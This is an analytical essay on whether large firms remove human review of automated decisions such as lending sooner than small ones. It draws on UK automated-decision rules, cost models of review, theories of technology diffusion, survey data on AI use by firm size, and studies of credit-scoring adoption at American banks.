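# Does competitive pressure push large firms to remove human review before small ones?

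## What it means to remove human review, and to do it first

Firms use software to make decisions that employees once made, such as whether to grant a loan, pay an insurance claim, buy a share, take down a post or refund a customer. In some of these processes, an employee still checks the software's decisions. *Human review* means that a person examines an automated decision and has the power, time and information to change it. An *automatic decision* is one that takes effect without any person examining the individual case. A firm that automates has to choose when to remove human review. On one plausible account, large firms do so sooner than small ones because competition forces them to.

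Large firms may not be the first to remove human review, because they have both more to gain and more to lose. A lender with a million applications a year would save a million reviews, while one with a thousand would save only a thousand, and the software may cost both about the same to build. But faulty software repeats its errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing program that overpays because of misleading text on a supplier's web page. The program places forty bad orders before the monthly check, whereas a clerk who misread the same page would have placed one. A similar fault in lending software would expose far more people at the larger lender. Whether size hastens or delays the end of human review therefore depends on whether savings or expected losses grow faster with size, and reasoning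 alone cannot settle that.

### Where a checkpoint can sit

A *checkpoint* is a point in a decision process where human review happens. Suppose a plumber applies online for £10,000 to replace a van. The bank's software collects the plumber's income and borrowing record, and a statistical model uses them to calculate a credit score, a number that predicts repayment.

At a checkpoint before the decision, a loan officer reads the score alongside the application and approves or refuses the loan, and the plumber waits until the officer gets to the file. At a checkpoint during execution, the software has already approved the loan and the bank is preparing the payment. An employee who watches outgoing payments can still stop this one if, say, the receiving account is in someone else's name. At a checkpoint on appeal, the software has already refused the loan, and a person opens the file only if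 the plumber complains.

A bank can remove any of these checkpoints and keep the others, so a claim that it "removed human review" should specify which one. Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, says in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), that a person must be involved before the firm applies the decision, while it can still be changed. For example, the ICO considers meaningful human involvement to be lacking when a bank's software sets credit limits in real time and staff look at a case only if the customer challenges the result.

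Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act, a firm that makes a solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, such as refusing them credit, must let that person obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced a general prohibition that had narrow exceptions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. So a British lender that "removes" human review will usually be postponing it until after the decision, and only people who complain will get it.

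The ICO also says the reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and enough training to understand the system's output and its limits. The reviewer must look at the data behind every case. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions had no human involvement. California's privacy rules set a similar standard. According to the National Law Review, they require reviewers to know how to interpret the output and to weigh it together with other relevant information.

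*Exception handling* is a middle ground between checking every case and checking none. The firm sends only unusual, uncertain or high-stakes cases to a person, and each case the software settles alone still counts as an automatic decision. The bank might let software settle every clear case and pass borderline scores to a loan officer. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) has a nearly equivalent category, "semi-autonomous" systems, which decide a range of matters alone and leave critical or ambiguous ones to human oversight.

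When a firm reviews only exceptions, how much protection remains depends heavily on how it picks them. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested a method that ranks hiring decisions by how strongly they appear biased. Reviewing the top 5% of that ranking found 55% of the candidates whom the system had harmed, compared with 6% when reviewing a random 5%. Counting reviewers therefore would not show whether an employer that cut review by 95% had kept more than half of review's protective effect or almost none of it.

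### Four ways of being first

Like "remove", "first" can mean several things. It can refer to the date when a firm first let any decision take effect automatically, the share of its decisions that now do, the highest stakes among those decisions, or whether the firm ever had human review to give up.

Old Bank and New Lender are two invented lenders. Old Bank receives 400,000 loan applications a year. In 2014 it let software approve small loans without a loan officer, and software now decides half of its applications, including loans of up to £25,000 to existing customers. New Lender opened in 2022 and has never employed a loan officer. Software decides all of its 20,000 applications a year, none for more than £5,000.

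| Measure | Old Bank | New Lender | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of first automatic decision | 2014 | 2022 | Old Bank |
| Share of decisions that are automatic | 50% | 100% | New Lender |
| Largest automatic loan | £25,000 | £5,000 | Old Bank |
| Ever had human review | Yes | No | Only Old Bank removed any |

Researchers could correctly conclude that the large firm led if they compared the dates when each firm first removed human review, or that the small firm led if they compared the share of review each had removed.

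Comparing firms by the date they automated makes large firms more likely to come first, because they tend to be older and a firm that opened in 2022 could not have automated in 2014. It would be fairer to count the years from a firm's founding, or from the arrival of usable software if that came later, and by that measure New Lender did not wait.

New Lender never had loan officers, so a study of removals would leave it out. But if small firms often start without reviewers, such a study would omit the small firms that automated most, and large firms would seem to have removed review first. Counting New Lender as a removal would also be misleading, because it never had to choose, as Old Bank did, whether to dismantle a review process that worked. It is better to report such firms separately. They still matter to the competition question, because a lender with no loan officers may be the rival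 whose speed leads Old Bank to remove its own.

Share and stakes have to be read together. Darapaneni and colleagues offer a small model of why. Let *a* be the share of a system's actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β the strength with which errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The expected cost per action is then

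T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

The first term is the cost of reviewers and the second is the harm, which rises at an increasing rate as *a* rises. When *h* is below *c*, the cheapest share to automate is a = (c − h) / (2βh), or everything if that comes to more than 1. With β at 1.5 and harm at three-tenths of the cost of a review, *a* is 0.78, so a person should look at roughly a fifth of cases. With harm at eight-tenths of the cost of a review, *a* drops to 0.08, and once harm exceeds that cost a person should look at everything. Since *h* differs between a £500 overdraft and a £300,000 mortgage, the model gives a separate value of *a* for each type of decision. Old Bank's 50% could therefore describe two very different banks, one where software settles every small loan and no mortgages, and one where it settles half of each. The model is a guide only to the shape of the problem, because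 nobody has estimated its parameters, as its creators acknowledge.

### What makes a firm large

Size can mean assets, staff or number of decisions. Official statistics mostly use staff. The government's *UK Business Data Survey* sets the threshold for a large business at 250 employees, so a building society with 300 employees is in the same class as a bank with 80,000.

A firm can be large by one of the three measures and small by another. A trading firm with 150 employees might use software that sends several million orders a day. It would be medium-sized by staff but make far more decisions than most banks. A private bank for the very rich, by contrast, might have enormous assets but make only a few hundred loans a year.

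The right measure of firm size depends on the explanation being tested. If large firms drop review because they can spread the cost of software over more cases, the relevant measure is the number of decisions they make. If they drop it because they can absorb the losses from a bad run of errors, assets matter more. Headcount is the easiest figure to find but probably the least informative, partly because a firm that dismisses its reviewers becomes smaller by that measure as a direct result of the choice being studied.

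### Size, competition and the two together

The idea that competitive pressure pushes large firms to remove human review before small ones combines three claims, any one of which could be true while the other two are false.

- The size claim is that large firms remove human review sooner than small ones, for whatever reason.
- The competition claim is that firms of any size remove it sooner when they expect to lose profit or customers to rivals that decide faster or more cheaply.
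- The interaction claim is that the same competitive pressure moves large firms more than it moves small ones.

A simple equation keeps them apart. Let *R* be the share of a firm's decisions that are automatic, *S* its size and *C* the competitive pressure on it:

R = k + pS + qC + r(S × C).

*k* is a baseline. If size and pressure are both measured from their averages, *p* is the effect of size under average pressure, *q* is the effect of pressure on a firm of average size, and *r* is the change in the effect of pressure for each one-unit increase in size. The size claim holds only if *p* is positive, the competition claim only if *q* is positive, and the interaction claim only if *r* is positive.

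Testing the size claim requires records from large and small firms that make the same type of decision under the same law. Comparing big banks with small estate agents would mostly measure the difference between banking and letting flats. Testing the competition claim requires observations from before and after a change in pressure that the firms did not cause, such as the arrival of an instant lender in some regions but not others. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models how such pressure might lead competing firms to automate more than they would if they decided jointly, because the lost wages reduce spending across the whole market and not just at the firm that cut the jobs. The model concerns jobs, not review, and its mechanism could operate among firms of identical size.

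Testing the interaction claim requires the most data, because it involves comparing large and small firms both with and without the pressure. Suppose the instant lender arrives and small banks go from 20% automatic decisions to 30%, while large banks go from 40% to 50%. Large banks automate more, and competition increases automation, but it does so by ten points in both groups, so there is no interaction. If the large banks had gone to 60%, there would be an interaction in percentage points but not in proportional terms, because both groups' shares would have grown by half. A researcher therefore has to choose the scale before looking at the results.

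The effects of size and competition are harder to separate in real markets because the two are related. Where a few firms dominate, the large firms may face the least pressure, and the fast rival that other firms fear may be the largest.

### Why adopting a tool is weaker evidence

Most figures measure adoption, meaning whether a firm uses an automated tool at all. A bank that gives its loan officers a credit score before they decide has adopted a tool without removing human review.

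The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) found a much larger gap between large firms and sole traders in AI use than in automatic decisions. Among businesses that handle digital data, 82% of large firms and 40% of sole traders used AI. Of those AI users, 8% of the large firms and 5% of the sole traders said they had a system that makes decisions without human involvement. Even this three-point gap is hard to interpret, because the question covered any such decision, from refusing a mortgage to sorting an inbox. The 2024 edition reported 10% for large firms and 1% for sole traders, but the two editions don't show a trend because the 2024 figures covered all businesses with digital data, whether or not they used AI.

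Finance shows the same pattern with the newest AI systems, agents that carry out tasks in several steps. In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents and 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Only about 100 firms completed the survey, and their answers were self-reported.

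A weakness throughout the evidence is that it relies on firms' descriptions of their own practices. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment by the ICO, observes that many organisations label their systems "decision support" and so do not count them as automated decision-making. It also cites the government's *AI Adoption Research*, with interviews conducted between February and May 2025, in which 84% of businesses using AI said they check its output and 2% reported no oversight at all. A manager who says "we check" may mean a careful second look or a click on "approve", which is nominal review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that at one company the share of code changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while silent approvals stayed near 50%.

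A firm's own logs would be better evidence of removal. For each type of decision, they could show when the software's output began to take effect without a sign-off, what share of cases still went to a person, and how often that person changed the result.

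## How scale changes the cost of keeping a person in the process

People who expect large firms to remove human review first usually argue that review adds a cost for every case, while most of the cost of software is paid once.

Let *N* be the number of decisions a firm makes in a year and *c* the cost of reviewing one. Let *e* be the added error cost, meaning the average extra loss per decision when nobody is there to catch mistakes. Let *F* be the fixed cost, which is what the firm spends each year on building, testing and maintaining the system, however many decisions the system makes. Automation pays when

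N(c − e) > F.

Suppose a review costs $20, removing it adds $4 of errors per decision, and the system that replaces reviewers costs $2 million a year. The firm saves $16 on each decision, so it needs 2,000,000 / 16 = 125,000 decisions a year to break even. A lender with Old Bank's 400,000 applications would gain $4.4 million a year. A lender with New Lender's 20,000 would lose $1.68 million and would do better to employ loan officers.

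The threshold depends heavily on the cost of errors. If added errors cost $12 per decision, it doubles to 250,000. At $20 or more, no volume is enough, because the firm loses money on every case.

The threshold also depends on what the firm already owns. A bank whose loan officers read a credit score before deciding has already paid for the scoring software. To remove the officers, it only has to pay for the extra testing and monitoring that an unsupervised system requires. If that costs $200,000 a year, the threshold is 12,500 decisions, which even a lender of New Lender's size exceeds. A firm too small to build such a tool can therefore still be large enough to save money by no longer reviewing the tool's output.

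### Renting the system

Now suppose a vendor offers the same system for $3 per decision and charges nothing up front. The condition becomes N(20 − 4 − 3) > 0, which holds for any firm that makes decisions, so there is no longer a size threshold. New Lender would gain $260,000 a year, and a lender with a hundred applications would gain $1,300.

Whether a firm should build its own system or rent one still depends on its size. An in-house system that costs $2 million a year works out to $5 per decision for Old Bank and $100 for New Lender, so both should rent. Building is cheaper only above about 667,000 decisions a year.

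Real contracts usually leave some fixed cost with the customer, who has to connect the vendor's system to its own records and test it on its own cases. If that work costs $65,000 a year, there is again a threshold, now at 5,000 decisions. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) says that AI may reduce a firm's minimum efficient scale, the smallest output at which its unit costs are about as low as they can get, but that larger firms can more easily absorb the upfront costs and fit the tools into their work.

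Cheap access seems to spread the use of AI. *KI in Unternehmen* (Engels and Scheufen, 2026) reports that about six in ten German firms in industry and related services now use AI, up from just under four in ten in 2024, and that many use only free tools. However, using a free chatbot is very different from using a system that refuses loans.

Latvian figures allow a rough comparison between kinds of software. According to *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026), from the national statistics office, Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, large firms were 7.4 times as likely as small ones to use business intelligence software, which analyses a firm's data to support decisions. They were 4.1 times as likely to use AI and 1.9 times as likely to pay for cloud services, which firms typically rent. We would expect this order if fixed costs held small firms back, but differences in need may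 explain part of it, since a bakery with twelve employees has little data to analyse.

### Which cases deserve a reviewer

The break-even condition concerns a whole year of decisions. Whether a person should look at one particular case is a separate calculation. Let *P* be the probability that the software has made an error in that case, *L* the loss if it has, and *D* the chance that a reviewer would detect the error. Without review the firm expects to lose P × L. A reviewer prevents a fraction *D* of that loss and costs *c*, so the firm should review the case when

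P × L × D > c.

If a review costs $20, an error costs $5,000 and reviewers catch 80% of errors, a review is worth paying for when the probability of error is above 20 / (5,000 × 0.8), or 0.5%. This cut-off doesn't depend on how many decisions the firm makes, so Old Bank and New Lender should both review a case with a 1% chance of error and let one with a 0.1% chance through without review.

The cut-off depends on the type of decision and the quality of the review. For a $500 loss it rises to 5%. For a $300,000 loss it falls to about one in 12,000, so a lender of any size should have a person check nearly every decision with that much at stake. If review is nominal and catches only 10% of errors, the cut-off for the $5,000 loss rises to 4%. A manager who saw how few errors the reviewers caught would then have a reason to send them fewer cases, even if they missed errors because they had too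 little time for each case.

The two calculations are consistent, because an added error cost of $4 per decision is what the firm would see if the average case had a 0.1% chance of error (0.001 × 5,000 × 0.8 = 4). The average case is therefore not worth reviewing, and a firm that had to review either every case or none would review none. But suppose 2% of cases have a 3% chance of error. Reviewing one of those costs $20 and saves $120, so exception handling gains either firm $100 per reviewed case. Old Bank would send 8,000 such cases a year to a person and come out $800,000 ahead, while New Lender would send 400 and come out $40,000 ahead.

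Scale does more to explain which firms build a system than which cases deserve review. It can still affect review indirectly, because a firm has to estimate *P* before it can use the rule. At an error rate of 0.1%, Old Bank has 400 errors a year to learn from and New Lender has 20, so Old Bank can probably sort risky cases from safe ones more accurately. *L* also depends on liability law, which determines how much of a customer's loss the bank has to count. A plumber wrongly refused a van loan, for example, may lose far more than the bank does.

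### One fault in every decision

Both calculations use averages, which hide the tendency of faulty software to repeat its errors.

Old Bank makes 400 errors a year at an error rate of 0.1%, and at $5,000 each they cost it $2 million. If the errors are independent, the annual count will nearly always fall between 360 and 440. If they all come from one fault that appears in one year out of ten, the long-run average is the same, but a year with the fault has 4,000 errors and a loss of $20 million.

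In a bad year, New Lender would make 200 errors and lose $1 million, the same loss per decision as the larger firm. Making more decisions therefore makes automation a worse choice for the larger firm only if losses grow faster than volume, for instance because 4,000 wrongful refusals attract a regulator's attention and 200 do not.

How the firm finds the fault also matters. If staff find it at a monthly check, Old Bank will have made twenty times as many bad decisions as New Lender. If they find it at the fiftieth complaint, the number of complaints will be the same at both firms, but Old Bank will have reached it in a twentieth of the time.

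Exception handling may not help much here, because software that misreads a case can also rate it as safe. Random checks avoid that problem. Suppose a fault corrupts 1% of decisions and reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see. A firm that checks about 370 random cases has a 95% chance of finding at least one corrupted decision. One such audit costs roughly $7,500 whatever the firm's volume, or 2 cents per decision at Old Bank and 37 cents at New Lender. Auditing is therefore also a fixed cost, so large firms pay less per decision to protect themselves against the fault that would cost them most. However, these spot checks would not meet the ICO's standard for human involvement.

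Renting a model changes who bears the risk. Fifty lenders of New Lender's size that use the same vendor's model together make a million decisions a year with it. A fault in that model affects all fifty at once, but each lender sees only its own 2% of the damage.

### When firms adopt

Economists were studying why some firms adopt new technology before others long before AI, and their theories disagree about the role of size.

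Edwin Mansfield treated the spread of a technology as imitation. In *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961), he argued that each firm that adopts a technology gives others evidence that it works, so adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Firms copy faster when the innovation is more profitable and requires a smaller investment. In *The Speed of Response of Firms to New Techniques* (1963), he found that larger firms tended to adopt sooner. On this account, small firms tend to follow large ones as the uncertainty fades.

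Paul David's explanation is closer to the break-even condition above. *The Mechanization of Reaping in the Ante-Bellum Midwest* (1966) examines why American farmers took so long to buy mechanical reapers. A reaper cost the same on a small farm as on a large one but saved labour on every acre, so it paid only above a certain acreage. David calculated that this threshold fell from about 46 acres of grain to about 35 during the 1850s, as labour became more expensive relative to the machine. The theory predicts adoption in strict order of size, starting with the largest, as the threshold falls. If the fixed cost in the lending example fell by 30% a year, the threshold would drop from 125,000 decisions to New Lender's 20,000 in a little over five years.

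Alan Olmstead objected in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture* (1975) that farmers shared reapers and hired them out to neighbours, so a farm's own acreage did not determine whether using one was worthwhile. Similarly, when a vendor charges per decision, a firm's size matters less to whether automation is worthwhile.

Jennifer Reinganum's *On the Diffusion of New Technology* (1981) models two identical firms that each commit in advance to an adoption date. Adoption gets cheaper over time, but the first firm to adopt earns more from it while the other waits. In equilibrium the firms choose different dates, so one adopts first even though neither is larger, better informed or better run.

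Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole let the firms watch and respond to each other in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). If leading is profitable, each firm wants to adopt just before its rival, so the first adoption happens earlier and earlier until leading is worth no more than following. If the gain from leading is small, both firms may instead wait and adopt together. The firms are again identical, so the model gives no reason to expect the large one to go first. Between unequal firms, the order would depend on which gains more by adopting before its rival.

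If size thresholds drive the removal of human review, lenders with similar volumes and costs should remove it at about the same time. If they remove it years apart, that would suggest imitation or strategy instead.

### AI use by firm size

Official surveys consistently find that large firms use AI more. In the United States, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using it in the spring of 2026, compared with under 20% of those with four or fewer, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six rounds of the same survey up to 4 October and found 40.7% for the largest firms. The lowest average was 21.1%, for firms with five to nine employees, while those with one to four averaged 23.3%. That ordering is hard to explain by fixed costs alone,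 though the two-point gap may be noise.

The American figures do not form one continuous series because the survey question changed in November 2025. It previously covered AI used in "producing goods or services" and now covers AI used in any business function. The share for the largest firms rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026, and the broader question could account for much of that increase.

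In the European Union, 20% of businesses used AI in 2025, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) gives a newer figure for German firms with at least ten employees: 37%, up from 26% a year earlier. The table compares the German figures by firm size, taken from Retail-News' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen in Deutschland nutzt inzwischen KI* (2026), with the Latvian figures, those from Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO), and those for the nearest American size groups.

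| Country and year | Small (10–49 staff) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250 or more) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2026 | 33% | not given | 73% | Retail-News |
| Latvia, 2026 | 15% | 29% | 63% | Centrālā statistikas pārvalde |
| Ireland, 2025 | 17% | 29% | 58% | CSO |
| United States, 2026 | 22–24% | 28–34% | 41% | Willison |

*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that small and medium-sized firms lagged behind large ones in every European country studied between 2021 and 2025. Eurostat reported a similar gap for 2021 and suggested complexity, economies of scale and cost as possible reasons.

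Part of the gap between large and small firms comes from how AI use is counted. A firm reports using AI if any part of it does, and large firms have more parts. If every department had an independent 5% chance of using AI, a firm with one department would have a 5% chance of reporting AI use, and a firm with twenty would have a 64% chance.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found higher AI use at younger and more productive firms. Large firms tend to be older, so a comparison by size alone may mix the opposing effects of size and age.

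All these figures measure AI use, not the absence of human review, and the two may differ widely. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 66% of the American firms that used AI used it only to augment tasks, meaning that it helped workers without taking over the work. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment.

### When checking becomes the scarce input

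The examples so far have held the cost of a review at $20. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking becomes the scarce input as AI output gets cheaper. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because verifying takes an experienced person's time, and that person may have to wait to learn whether earlier judgements were right. As a result, the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can afford to check widens.

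On this view, AI first became popular for chat, images and short pieces of code because a person can check them in seconds. Longer and higher-stakes tasks take longer to check. Ten reviewers who each work 1,500 hours a year and handle three files an hour can check 45,000 files a year. If cheap software raises the number of files to 450,000, the reviewers can check one in ten.

The firm could hire ninety more reviewers, but Catalini and colleagues expect trained people to become harder to find, because firms are automating the junior work that future experts would have learned from, and today's experts are recording their judgements as data that trains their replacements. If the price of a review doubled to $40, the cut-off in the $5,000 example would rise from 0.5% to 1%, and cases between those two figures would no longer be reviewed, even though they would be no safer than before. Using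 AI to check AI may not make up for the lost reviews, because two systems with similar training tend to miss the same errors.

According to this argument, deploying unchecked systems eventually becomes "privately rational". The firm keeps the whole saving, but customers and everyone else who relies on the output bear part of the loss, so the firm's *L* in the case-level rule is smaller than society's.

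The argument depends on how quickly the software improves. If a case's chance of error falls from 1% to 0.2%, the case no longer needs a reviewer, even at $20. Better tools can also make each review more useful, as the ranking of hiring decisions by apparent bias did. Catalini and colleagues list such tools among the forces that could make the gap widen more slowly.

The theory's implications for firm size are unclear. Under the theory, the ability to absorb rare, large losses is highly valuable, which would let firms with more capital go without review sooner. But firms can also compete on verification under the theory, and a large firm might keep its reviewers because customers will pay for checked results. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to let one person work at the scale of a traditional start-up, so a firm's headcount would have almost no relation to the number of decisions it makes.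 A one-person lender that handled a million applications a year would be tiny by any official measure, and its owner could check only about 4,500 of them at three files an hour.

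## Automated lending decisions at large and small banks

Bank lending offers an unusually long record of firms choosing between software and loan officers. Since 1998, American researchers have asked banks of different sizes whether they let software approve or refuse small-business loans without human review.

Analysts built the first scoring models for small-business loans by sorting past loans by whether the borrower had fallen behind, then looking for facts about applicants that predicted the difference. According to *Small Business Credit Scoring and Credit Availability* (Berger and Frame, 2005), they might try 50 or 60 facts but use only 8 to 12, because many overlapped. Banks had long thought small firms too varied to score, until analysts found that the owner's personal credit history was a good predictor of whether a very small firm would repay. In 1995 Fair, Isaac and Company, which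 sells scores to lenders, introduced a model based on more than 5,000 applications to 17 large banks.

A typical model has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ,

where *p* is the probability of default, each *x* is a fact about the applicant and each *b* is a weight estimated from the old loans. Suppose the right-hand side comes to −3 for a plumber with a clean record and rises by 0.8 with each recent late payment. The probability of default is then about 5% with a clean record, 10% with one late payment and 20% with two.

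The bank also needs a cut-off. If it earns $1,000 when a plumber repays and loses $8,000 when one defaults, lending breaks even at a default probability of 1,000 / 9,000, or 11%. Software can then approve the plumber with one late payment and refuse the plumber with two, without anyone reviewing either file. Barnett Banks, a Florida lender, reported that scoring cut its processing time from more than three weeks to less than a day, according to Padhi, Woosley and Srinivasan's *Credit Scoring and Small Business Lending in Low- and Moderate-Income Communities*.

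A loan officer might approve a plumber with a low credit score, knowing that he missed two payments while in hospital and has since won a contract with a school. A bank can use this knowledge by showing the officer the score and leaving the decision to the officer. Berger, Frame and Miller (2002), in *Credit Scoring and the Availability, Price, and Risk of Small Business Credit*, distinguish "rules" banks, which decide by purchased scores alone, from "discretion" banks, which consider the score along with whatever else they know. Only the rules banks have given up human review.

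### Hard and soft information

Economists call a credit score *hard information* because it is a number that is easy to store and means the same to someone who has never met the borrower. A loan officer's impression of a borrower is *soft information*, which is difficult to put into a number and loses much of its meaning for someone who doesn't know the people and the place. The *Small Business Lending Survey* from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at American banks, points out that an officer who reads a business plan and gives it a mark has "hardened" it. The officer can send the mark to head office but can't pass on most of the reasons for it.

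Small banks find it easier to use soft information, such as a loan officer's personal knowledge of a borrower. The person who approves a loan at a small bank may have known the borrower for years, while head office at a large bank cannot easily tell whether an officer's good opinion of a borrower reflects sound judgment or friendship. Large banks therefore often required loans to meet standard financial ratios even before they had credit scores, and local staff became reluctant to make loans that fell short, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Small business loans small banks and a big change in technology*.

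Bank size therefore affects human review in a second way, apart from the threshold at which volume pays for the software. A large bank has already lost much of what its loan officers know, so it gives up less by removing them. In the break-even condition N(c − e) > F, the added error cost *e* is lower for the large bank even if both banks use the same software. If small banks keep human review because of the fixed cost, they should remove it as scores get cheaper, but if they keep it because of soft information, they may retain their loan officers even when the software costs almost nothing.

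The FDIC's 2022 survey found that small banks rely more than large ones on what their staff know. About 1,300 banks answered, and the FDIC counted those with at least $10 billion in assets as large. Decision-makers met loan applicants at 95% of banks with less than $500 million in assets and at 24% of those with more than $50 billion. For loans of $25,000, 81% of small banks and 44% of large ones considered the loan officer's assessment in most or all cases. The FDIC also scored banks from 0 to 100 on how many kinds of information they used and how often. For the same loans, small and large banks scored similarly on hard information (58 and 54), but small banks scored much higher on soft information (54 and 35).

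### Which large banks adopted scoring first

In January 1998 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta telephoned 190 of the 200 largest American banking organisations, leaving out ten that were credit card banks or did little small-business lending. It asked whether they used credit scoring for small-business loans and, if so, since when, and 99 answered. *The Effect of Credit Scoring on Small-Business Lending* (Frame, Srinivasan and Woosley, 2001) used these answers and found that credit scoring was associated with an 8.4% larger share of small-business loans in a bank's portfolio.

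Akhavein, Frame and White (2001), in *The Diffusion of Financial Innovations*, used the same answers to study which banks adopted scoring first. Of the 95 organisations with the necessary data, 55 had adopted it by June 1997. (The abstract says 56, but the yearly counts add up to 55.) Nine adopted before 1995, nine in 1995, 28 in 1996 and nine in 1997. The 1996 surge came just after Fair, Isaac began selling its model.

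Their main tool was a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a bank adopts in a given year if it has not already done so. At the start of 1996, for example, 77 of the 95 banks had yet to adopt. Since 28 did so that year, the hazard was 36%, up from 10% the year before. The model relates the time until adoption, *T*, to a bank's assets, *A*, and ten other characteristics:

ln T = b₀ − 0.197 ln A + (other characteristics) + error.

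Doubling a bank's assets shortens the expected wait to adopt by about 13% (2^−0.197 ≈ 0.87), or roughly seven months off the model's median wait of about four and a half years. The evidence for this effect is only suggestive, with a p-value of 0.06, meaning that if assets had no effect, an estimate at least this far from zero would turn up about 6% of the time. Banks in the New York Federal Reserve district also adopted sooner, perhaps because they could more easily hire people who build lending models. The chief executive's education and years in the job made no clear difference.

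These banks ranged from about $1.4 billion to about $230 billion in assets, so the result compares large banks with very large ones and is not evidence about very small lenders.

The estimated effect of market concentration was close to zero (coefficient 0.0006, p = 0.9996), but the margin of error is wide. The reported figures imply that a one-standard-deviation difference in concentration could have shortened or lengthened the wait by roughly 15%, about as much as doubling a bank's assets. The measure is also a poor proxy for competitive pressure because it averages the Herfindahl-Hirschman index over the local areas where a bank operates. Scoring lets distant lenders compete for the same borrowers, so a bank that dominates its county could still fear losing customers to a lender in another state.

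Akhavein and colleagues checked their results with a tobit model of how many years each bank had used scoring by June 1997. Banks that had not adopted it all have a value of zero, although some were about to adopt and others had no plans to, and a tobit model allows for these differences. Doubling assets was associated with about half a year more of use (p = 0.02). Organisations made up of many separately chartered banks adopted later. Organisations with more branches seemed to adopt earlier, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.13).

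In the abstract of the published version, Akhavein, Frame and White (2005) report that organisations with more branches adopted earlier in both models, and they do not mention assets. In the 2001 hazard model, however, the number of branches had no clear effect (p = 0.46). A likely reason for the difference is that the effects of assets and branches are hard to separate. The two measures had a correlation of 0.80 in the 2001 data, so a modest change to the model could shift the estimated effect from one to the other.

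The number of branches also measures size, but it suggests a different mechanism. Berger and Frame interpret the pattern of many branches and few charters as a sign of centralisation. A bank with 500 branches under one charter can run every application through one process, while a group of 38 separate banks, the most in the sample, may let each bank handle its own lending. If so, the relevant measure of size is the number of decisions that pass through a single system, which total assets only roughly indicate.

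### From using scores to deciding automatically

Of the 99 large banks that answered the 1998 survey, 62 used credit scores for small-business loans. Berger and Frame report that 41.9% of those 62 approved or refused some applications automatically, which is 26 banks, or about a quarter of all that answered. According to Padhi and colleagues, most of these 26 banks did so only for loans under $50,000.

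Smaller banks answered similar questions in a 2005 survey for the US Small Business Administration. In *The Surprising Use of Credit Scoring in Small Business Lending*, Berger, Cowan and Frame (2009) analysed the answers of 299 community banks, which have assets of up to $1 billion. They report that 29 of them, or 17%, made lending decisions automatically, compared with 42% for large banks.

The 17% appears to come from counting 29 banks twice. It is 29 divided by 167, which is the sum of 29 "auto decision" banks and 138 "supplementing" banks, where a person decides with the help of the score. But only 138 community banks used scores for these loans, so the 138 seem to already include the 29. The table gives the shares on a consistent basis.

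| | Large banks, 1998 | Community banks, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that answered | 99 | 299 |
| Used credit scores | 62 (63%) | 138 (46%) |
| Approved or refused automatically | 26 | 29 |
| Share of scoring banks | 42% | 21% |
| Share of all banks that answered | 26% | 10% |
| Source | Berger and Frame | Berger and colleagues |

Large banks were about a third more likely than community banks to use scores, and among banks that used scores, large ones were twice as likely to make decisions automatically based on them. Differences in how banks used scores after adopting them therefore accounted for most of the gap in automatic decisions. The community banks also had seven more years to get used to the technology, so the gap in any single year was probably wider.

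The cost of building a credit-scoring model can't explain much of the difference between large and small banks, because few banks built their own. In 1998, 87% of the large banks that used scores relied on an outside vendor's model, and vendors typically charged for each score, as Berger, Frame and Miller note. Testing and monitoring a model would still have cost a small bank more per loan.

Eighteen of the community banks said they had been using scores since 1994 or before, when most large banks had not started. They made up 6% of the community banks sampled, however, compared with 9% for the large banks. Sixteen of the eighteen also used only the owner's consumer credit score, which the 1998 survey of large banks did not cover, so a large bank that did the same in 1994 would not have counted as an adopter.

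Among community banks, size made little difference to the use of automatic decisions. Of the banks that used credit scoring, 12 of 56 (21%) with less than $100 million in assets decided automatically, compared with 11 of 56 (20%) in the next size group and 6 of 26 (23%) in the group with $500 million to $1 billion. The counts are small, but if automatic decisions had spread steadily from larger banks to smaller ones, the share should have risen more with size.

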